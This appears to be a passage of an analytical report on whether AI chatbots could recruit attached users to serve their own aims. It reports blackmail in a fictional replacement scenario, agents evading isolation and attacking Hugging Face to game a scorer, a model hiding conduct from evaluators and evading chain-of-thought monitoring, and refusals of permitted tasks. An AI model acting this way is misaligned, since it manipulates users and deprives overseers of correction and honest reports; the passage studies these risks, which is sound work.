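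The argument assumes an AI that does every remote job better than people, tries hard to deceive them, and faces no safeguards. A rival AI might expose the lie, but according to the essay, it might not want to or be able to. Today's chatbots have nothing like this control over what most people read, though attached users are a partial exception. If Helen has stopped seeing her friends and takes every question to the chatbot, drift has already given it much of the trust, and some of the control, that the essay describes.

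*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a slower strategy. A model that could not safely seize power would instead make its own shutdown unpopular. It would build a following, win over institutions that benefit from that following, and gradually change what society lets AI do. It would offer devotion to some people and practical advantages to others. The essay puts the share of the public that readily takes up fanatical new beliefs at 25–30%, but this is a guess, given without data.

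Its author is very uncertain about the scenario. The scenario requires a long period in which models understand people extremely well but can't take control by force. It also assumes one AI is far ahead of the rest, whereas several companies now have models of similar ability. One reader added that the strategy doesn't need a misaligned model, because a company could order its model to carry it out.

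The #keep4o campaign won GPT-4o a reprieve of only about six months, which gives some idea of how much a following can protect a model. Helen's 3,000 readers might likewise delay a vote on the bill without defeating it.

### Carrying a purpose across conversations

When a chatbot drifts with a user, the user provides most of the continuity between conversations by coming back every evening, pasting in old messages or restoring a persona from a spore. The chatbot's memory may add some facts about the user. A goal itself might not need any memory, because if training had built it into the model, every copy would start every conversation with it.

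Keeping track of progress is harder. To follow up with Helen, the model would need a record of the article she promised last week and why she hesitated. A chatbot also usually has to wait for her to write first, so it could not contact her if she stopped writing.

Luna's record suggests that agents were still unreliable at this in 2026, even with tools and stored notes. Luna wrote a staff handbook and then lost track of it. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave warnings and extra training for months without enforcing its own policy. According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), Luna looked at the handbook again only after an Andon Labs staff member prompted it to. It first recommended a formal warning, then dismissal after the staff member asked whether the employee was "really the right fit". Andon Labs' chief executive,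 Lukas Petersson, admitted that this was a leading question.

Perrigo reported the dismissal in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). In The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Petersson concludes from it that agents often fail to act without a direct prompt. A recruiter with this weakness would lose most of its recruits through neglect. But this is only one case of one agent forgetting one policy. Luna kept running the shop for months, so it can't have forgotten its main instruction in the same way.

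Recruiting many people at once would also require copies of the model to share information about what each had done. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says that mass persuasion is harder when copies share no memory, but suggests that they could coordinate through shared documents. Agents can do something similar. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. The essay recommends that governments avoid large memory banks shared between copies. Without one, a thousand copies could all have the goal of defeating the bill, but none would have a record that another had already persuaded Helen's deputy.

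### Keeping a recruit well and the purpose hidden

Delusional spirals make people poor recruits. A spiral can end in hospitalization, a break with family, or a lawsuit that puts the whole conversation on record. If Helen started writing that the chatbot was God, her readers would stop taking her views on the bill seriously.

A chatbot that recruited users would have to encourage them to sleep, see people and keep their jobs, and contradict them when a belief threatened to make them look foolish. Training on user approval does little to encourage this behavior, because users in a delusional spiral often like the replies that harm them. A model that did it well would also be hard to tell from a well-designed chatbot, so the successful cases would be the least likely to reach a support group or a psychiatrist.

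No published test seems to have measured whether a model can keep someone well in order to use them. Most of the people in Lopez's survey did not appear psychotic, but this doesn't show that their personas had protected them, because people too ill to post would not have been in the survey.

There is more evidence on hiding a purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes policy experiments in which researchers gave a model a covert goal. They told it to use manipulative tactics with some participants and not to deceive others. At least one of eight tactics, which included appeals to fear and guilt, appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first group and 8.8% in the second, but the two groups were about equally willing to sign the petition. On policy questions, then, a model with a covert goal lost little by mostly avoiding tactics that people might notice.

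People are also bad at recognising false claims. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). But someone who misses a false statement in a 14-minute conversation might still notice, over several months, that every subject leads back to the same bill.

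Luna left things out without being told to. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their boss. When one applicant asked whether he would speak to a human during the process, it said no. The omission may have been an oversight, and a direct question was enough to reveal it. Helen could also ask her chatbot directly, and even if she believed a lie, the developer might read the conversation.

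### Giving people tasks and checking the results

A chatbot that only validates its user still suggests things to do, such as setting up a website or writing to a company, but it accepts whatever the user says about having done them. A chatbot that recruits its users would need to break its aim into tasks, check whether people had completed them, and act when they hadn't.

Agents directed people in this way throughout 2026, for goals that other people had set. Andon Labs' founders gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to run a shop with two employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired and managed the staff, and hired contractors, while Andon Labs remained the legal employer and guaranteed the staff's pay. Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day but got one of the staff to come in at the last minute,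 a small example of trying another way when a plan fails. Another Andon Labs agent, running a café, advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, as Fortune (2026) reported. People had decided to open the café, although Petersson described the arrangement as having no human "decision-makers".

Agents can also hire strangers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post paid tasks through a software connection. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it at the time as probably a gimmick. By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people willing to work.

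Much of the hiring is less autonomous than it looks. For two hours in October, a man in Budapest held up a sign saying an AI had hired him. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the client was a Hungarian artist who paid $70 to try out the hiring site. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the tasks. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall and filming it, but the listing gave no reason, so we can't tell whose goal the task served.

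*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site from February. Software had posted 99 of them, but a person can use such software too. An account named "Cursor Agent" offered parts of a coding job, and one named "Clawdia" requested an urgent delivery. The timing of the posts suggested that agents were acting on their own, though the researchers couldn't rule out a person behind them. In the clearest cases of abuse, such as paying people to create fraudulent accounts, a human supplied the intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) likewise describes people giving tasks to agents, which pass them to workers.

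The worker at the end of such a chain may not know who is at the top. The site labelled 300 of the 303 clients as human, including all 99 that had used software. Workers see their own task but not its purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a filter would therefore have to recognise harmful combinations of steps that look harmless individually, though it cautions against generalising from one young website.

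Clients often ask for proof that the work was done. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 37.1% required a photograph, 26.6% a video and 19.4% repeated checks. The audit covers only what clients asked for, so it can't show whether anyone looked at the proof. One of the researchers on the February study completed a small task and sent in a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

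None of this is recruitment as long as the goal comes from a person, but it shows that a model with money could get a parcel collected or a photograph taken without an attached user. Helen's help is harder to buy because her readers trust her and she would speak from conviction. The model could also check her work easily by reading the next issue of the newsletter.

### Helen's recruitment, step by step

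| Step | What the model would do | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose her | Notice that she is attached to the chatbot and has readers | Spotting susceptible users: only in tests. Screening for useful people: observed, for a job people assigned. Both together: not at all |
| Move her to act | Get her to print an article against the bill | Only in tests, and only for cheap actions |
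| Keep its purpose | Remember her promise and ask about it later | Observed in a shop, for a goal people set, with serious lapses |
| Keep her well and unsuspecting | Protect her standing with readers and hide its interest in the bill | Hiding a goal: only in tests. Keeping a recruit well: not at all |
| Give her tasks and check them | Suggest further articles and read what she prints | Observed, for goals people set |

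A model that had each ability might still be unable to combine them. Pressing Helen to write more would make her more useful, but it would also give her and her readers more chances to notice the pattern. As a rough illustration, if each of the five steps worked half the time, independently of the others, one attempt in 32 would succeed. Recruiting 100 users like Helen would then take about 3,200 attempts, and the 3,100 failures would leave many conversations in which a user or the developer could see what the model had asked users to do.

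## Do current models have aims that would lead them to recruit?

A model could have every ability needed to recruit Helen and still never recruit anyone, because it would also need certain dispositions, or lasting tendencies to act in certain ways. Its goal would have to outlast the conversation, so that the monitoring bill still mattered after Helen logged off. It would have to treat her as a means to that goal and be willing to deceive her if the truth would put her off. It would also have to be willing to give up some of her approval now for her help later.

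A recruiter can sometimes succeed without deceiving the recruit. Helen already dislikes the bill, so the chatbot might tell her that it wants the bill defeated and ask her for an article. But if its developer never intended it to have that goal, an open request would reveal the goal in a conversation the developer might read. A misaligned recruiter would therefore usually have a reason to hide its goal from its developer, even if it had no reason to hide it from Helen.

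### What a flatterer would never do

Flatterers and recruiters both say false things, and both may treat people as means, since a flatterer uses people to get good ratings. Their behaviour differs most when pleasing a user now would make her less able to help the chatbot later. Suppose Helen says that her neighbours are spying on her through the street lights and that she will print the story in her newsletter. A flatterer would agree with her because agreement pleases her, while a recruiter would talk her out of printing it because she would be less useful to it if her readers stopped trusting her.

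Let c be the approval that the model loses by contradicting her, V the value it places on her later help, and p the amount by which contradicting her raises the chance of getting that help. Contradicting her is worthwhile for the model if

c < p × V.

A model that values only approval in the current conversation places no value on later help (V is zero), so it never accepts a lower rating to gain that help. If contradicting Helen lowers its rating by three points and raises the chance of her help by 10 percentage points, a model will contradict her only if it values that help at more than 30 points.

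Patience alone doesn't identify a recruiter. An honest assistant would also tell Helen that she was mistaken and accept the low rating.

| | What it seeks beyond the current conversation | When it accepts a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | Nothing | Never |
| Honest assistant | Nothing for itself | When the user needs to hear the truth |
| Model rewarded for return visits | The user's return | When this makes the user more likely to come back |
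| Recruiter | Its own goal | When this makes the user more likely to help |

The known spirals show little sign of any patient strategy. A patient recruiter would have talked its users out of beliefs that made them useless to it, but in the Human Line Project's reports, chatbots almost never contradicted a delusion. The project is a support group, however, so its reports would probably include few users whose chatbots had talked them out of their delusions.

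### The hedge fund manager's money

Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, don't see recruitment in these cases. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that chatbots don't appear to be strategic about causing as much psychosis as possible. When ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager "wrapped around its finger", it did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. They conclude that chatbots in August 2025 had no mature, consistent preference for deluded affirmation, only local habits that pushed towards it.

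A missed opportunity is stronger evidence against the goal when a model with the goal would have been more likely to take it. Suppose a model with the goal would take each opportunity with probability q, and a model without it would never ask for the money. Each missed opportunity then multiplies the odds that the model has the goal by 1 − q. If q is 50%, five missed opportunities divide the odds by 32. If q is 5%, because the model would seldom think of such a scheme or manage to carry it through, five missed opportunities lower the odds by less than a quarter.

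For the chatbots of 2025, q was probably low. ChatGPT would have had to see that the man's money was useful, think of paying strangers, and persuade him to do it over several conversations. Models of 2026 have carried out plans at least as indirect, so if they also didn't take such opportunities, that would be stronger evidence that they lack aims that would lead them to recruit. But nobody appears to have searched recent chat logs for such opportunities.

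The argument also applies to only one goal, keeping users chatting, for which paid chatters would have been useful. A model that aimed to avoid retirement might have preferred the man to write to OpenAI.

A patient recruiter may pass up an opportunity on any one evening to wait for a better one. But if every missed opportunity is put down to patience, no chat log could contradict the theory. Patience is also no longer a convincing explanation once waiting has no point. If GPT-4o had been waiting to ask users for favours, it should have asked in the last two weeks before its retirement, when users could tell it what was coming.

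### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried by another feature of the same cases. ChatGPT will readily agree that nobody should flatter a person on the edge of psychosis, and it can describe how to avoid doing so, but it still flatters such a person in a long conversation. They compare it to an invented man called John, who says it is wrong to tell pre-psychotic friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe, but keeps telling them so. They wouldn't give John an enormous amount of power, whatever his reason.

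We can draw that conclusion without knowing John's motive, but we would need to know his motive to predict whether he would recruit his friends. He may want something from them, or he may be unable to bear disappointing them.

A chatbot's knowledge also doesn't show that it has a goal. Training can shape its replies to a general question about psychosis separately from its replies to a message in the middle of a delusional spiral. Gemini helped Allan Brooks out of his delusion because it assessed ChatGPT's claims without the earlier conversation and found them baseless. But when New York Times journalists tested whether Gemini could fall into the same kind of conversation, it did. Gemini had the same knowledge both times, but it was responding to different text. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages do the most to sustain a delusion.

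Yudkowsky and Soares add that the flattery went on for months while OpenAI was trying to stop it. In an emergency change in April 2025, the company replaced ChatGPT's instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid flattery, but the chatbot continued to flatter people, sometimes less blatantly. A new instruction doesn't undo the training that produced a habit, so the habit can persist without the model defending it as a goal. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 on examples that taught it not to over-agree, sycophantic replies in the company's own targeted tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect smarter models to learn to fake good behaviour in such tests. GPT-5 probably wasn't doing so, since Kirgis and colleagues also found it much less harmful than GPT-4o on the ordinary ChatGPT website.

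Better evidence of a goal would come from a model that knew better, met an obstacle and looked for a way around it.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic published the best-known experiments of this kind in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues). The experiments placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the main scenario, the model handles a firm's email, can write to anyone, and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails show that an executive will replace it at five o'clock that afternoon with a model that has a different goal, and that he is having an affair.

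| Model | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers also ran a version in which nothing threatened the model and the company's plans did not conflict with its goal, and no model blackmailed anyone. That comparison resembles Ward and colleagues' test for intention, because the models did not use blackmail when they had nothing to gain from it. In another version, the replacement would have pursued the same goal as the old model, and some models still used blackmail. Perhaps they valued their own continuation, didn't believe the new model would do the job, or were following the plot the emails suggested.

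Many people objected that the scenarios were contrived, and Lynch and colleagues largely agreed. They had deliberately closed off the model's other options and put the affair and the replacement together in a small set of emails. This setup resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers can predict what comes next. The researchers also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

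To check whether Claude Opus 4 was just playing along, researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If these statements reflect how the model understood the scenario, an obviously artificial test makes a model look better than it is. But the model classified the runs itself, so whatever led it to call a run a test may also have led it not to blackmail the executive.

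These results bear on some of the dispositions more than others. The models treated a person as a means to reach a goal, which the researchers had given most of them in a sentence or two. They didn't have to be patient, since the deadline was hours away and one email was enough. The executive was also a stranger with a secret, whereas Helen would have to go on trusting the chatbot for months, so blackmail would be a poor way to keep her.

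### Tests of 2026 models

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, then its newest frontier model, by putting several Claude agents in a shared workspace to compete for resources and for good marks on their tasks. According to ITmedia's Japanese article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent, hid its own unwanted conduct from the evaluation and made another agent's evaluation worse. In other tests it misled evaluators or users about the quality of its work. Anthropic designed these conditions to bring out bad behaviour, and the article gives no rates for any of it.

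Mythos 5 also refused some tasks it considered unethical and tried to negotiate the scope of others it had permission to do. A pure flatterer would have done neither, since refusing work displeases the person who asked for it. So at least one current model will put something else ahead of approval. In these cases that seems to have been avoiding harm, which is roughly what Anthropic trains its models to care about. ITmedia reports that Anthropic was still concerned, because a model that applies its own standards is harder to predict.

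The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

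A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily behave differently because of it. But if a simulated Helen mentions her divorce, her newsletter and her dislike of the bill in the first few messages, such a model might see an obvious trap. If it then asked her for nothing, developers would learn little about what it would do with a real person.

### Agents that enlisted other agents

The clearest record of models recruiting anyone comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking benchmark that unintentionally included impossible tasks. The company meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report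 for METR, examined the agents' aims using about 1,300 transcripts that included their chains of thought.

The agents mostly wanted a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. When one approach failed, they tried another, so their behaviour was goal-directed. In their reasoning, they described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

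Some of the agents' experiments required a volunteer that would probably fail its own task. The agent that coordinated much of the work often made a long-running agent the "recruiter". The recruiter looked for agents with little of their working budget left and persuaded them to take the risk, sometimes by putting considerable pressure on them. It told one agent that the agent had already spoiled its own chance of a score, that the experiment could save hundreds of others, and that the agent should honour its commitment.

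This has most of what Helen's recruitment would need. The recruiters chose targets who had little to lose, appealed to their sense of obligation and gave them a specific task. The volunteers accepted a worse result for themselves so that others could benefit. A model that sought only its own score would probably not do that, although many of the volunteers expected to fail anyway.

But the recruiters enlisted other agents, not users. Their targets were running on the same model or a similar one, mostly had the same problem and already wanted the same solution, so they needed little persuading. The recruiters didn't have to win a target's trust over months or keep the target well. When the agents considered a plan to trick people into giving them access, the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed it. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation*,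 writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. As an example of the most severe cases, he describes an agent submitting a malicious code change with a misleading description.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors disclaim any expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may be right, but the agents didn't need volition to choose volunteers and pressure them. What matters for Helen is whether a system will keep looking for people who can help it, and these agents kept looking for other agents.

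The agents had an ordinary aim, which was to finish a task that they couldn't complete honestly. The same persistence in a chatbot whose task was to keep users happy would lead to something like the exploitation of gameable users. It could also lead an agent whose task had stalled to recruit a person whose password, money or signature it needed.

OpenAI limited the investigation to one period and seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. They could not experiment on the internal model that accounted for most of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

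### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing ends that nobody intended. Its claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both undetected and present in most situations. It rates the overall risk "low". The rating in February was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

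METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

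This gives little reassurance about recruitment. If the risk is low because of what models can't do, the low risk is weak evidence of what they are disposed to do, and the risk should rise as they become more capable. A model also needs far less ability to get an article from Helen than to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use of its models less likely than from use within the company, but the people a chatbot could recruit are mostly outside the company.

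Anthropic also says it may have underestimated context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. A chatbot that recruited only users who were attached to it and had an audience would be misaligned in this way. Williams and colleagues showed that standard tests can easily miss a model that behaves badly with 2% of its users.

### Rewards for coming back

Drift could become purposeful if developers rewarded a model when users kept returning over weeks. This training would favor a reply that got a low rating at the time if it made the user more likely to come back. The model might learn to end a conversation at an interesting point, to make the user feel guilty about staying away, or to discourage a friendship that took up the user's time.

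Companies use return visits to choose between models. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) report that the companion app Chai trained a scoring model on signs of user engagement and used it to pick among candidate replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that people who tried the flattering GPT-4o update in OpenAI's comparison test were more likely to return each day, and that OpenAI counted this in the update's favour.

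Large companies certainly have enough users to measure such effects. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of users that an experiment needs in each group is about

16 × s × (1 − s) / d²,

where s is the share of users who come back and d is the change that the company wants to detect. If half of them come back, a company needs about 40,000 users per group to detect a change of one percentage point, and 4 million to detect a tenth of a point, which is still a small part of ChatGPT's audience.

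But these comparisons choose between whole versions of a model or rank single replies. Teaching a model to plan over weeks would require giving one reply some of the credit for a much later visit, despite everything that happened in between. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm even when rewards were spread over ten steps in one conversation. Nobody has published evidence that a chatbot learned a strategy lasting several weeks from rewards of this kind.

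Such a model would seek visits, so at first it would act like one that exploits gameable users, but over a longer period. It would become a recruiter if it got users to do other things that brought visits, such as inviting friends. Rewards for new users could teach it to ask for such invitations. Retirements are too rare for training to reward replies that prevent them, so a model would probably ask users to protest its retirement only if it worked out for itself that retirement would end the visits.

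### A persona with a memory

A goal might also last because someone writes it down. If a chatbot's notes describe a persona that wants continuity and has asked the user to build a website, each new conversation starts with that wish and that unfinished request. The model plays the character and adds to the notes, which carry over to the next conversation. The model may have no lasting goal of its own, but it would look much as if it did to a user who meets the same character every evening.

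There is good evidence for parts of this route. Spiral Personas professed wishes that went beyond the conversation, and their users carried spores from one model to another. The July 2026 agents did something similar without a user. The agent that started the main message board handed its research to another agent with the same task and more time, which then coordinated much of the later cheating. The messages remained even when an agent's memory was reset, so the project could outlast any of the agents in it.

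Those agents also had task instructions that gave each of them a reason to pursue what the notes described. A chatbot reading a spore has only the notes and its training. Nobody has measured how consistently a persona pursues a written goal when the user loses interest in it. In CivAI's account, the ChatGPT persona that confessed to its user dropped its story at the first direct question.

In most cases the user also controls the notes and can edit or delete them. A persona that depends on its recruit to preserve its goal is therefore in a weak position unless it can store copies elsewhere. This weakness would give it a reason to ask for websites and for help moving to other models, though a devoted user might provide both without being asked.

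### Devoted users who are already there

The remaining route to recruitment requires no change in the chatbot that caused the drift. One model flatters a user until she trusts it completely. Later, a different model, or the same one working as an agent on an unrelated task, needs a person's help, and she is available. It doesn't have to be good at winning people over, because she is already devoted.

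Devoted users and agents that use whatever they find to reach a goal have each existed separately. GPT-4o had thousands of users who would campaign for it. The agents of July 2026 pursued their goal using Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and a rented computer belonging to someone else. A devoted user could be just as useful to such an agent.

So far, the agents that pursued goals most persistently have worked on technical problems with no attached users to talk to, and the chatbots with attached users have had little to do besides talk. A product could combine persistent goals with attached users, for example a companion that remembers months of conversation and also carries out long tasks with a browser and a payment card. If a task stalled, the companion would already have a record of who trusted it enough to help.

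No published case shows a model recruiting ordinary users to further an aim of this kind. Luna hired staff because people had told it to run a shop, and the recruiters of July 2026 approached only other agents. The closest case is the recruitment plan that two Spiral Personas exchanged, but its aim may have come from one of their users.
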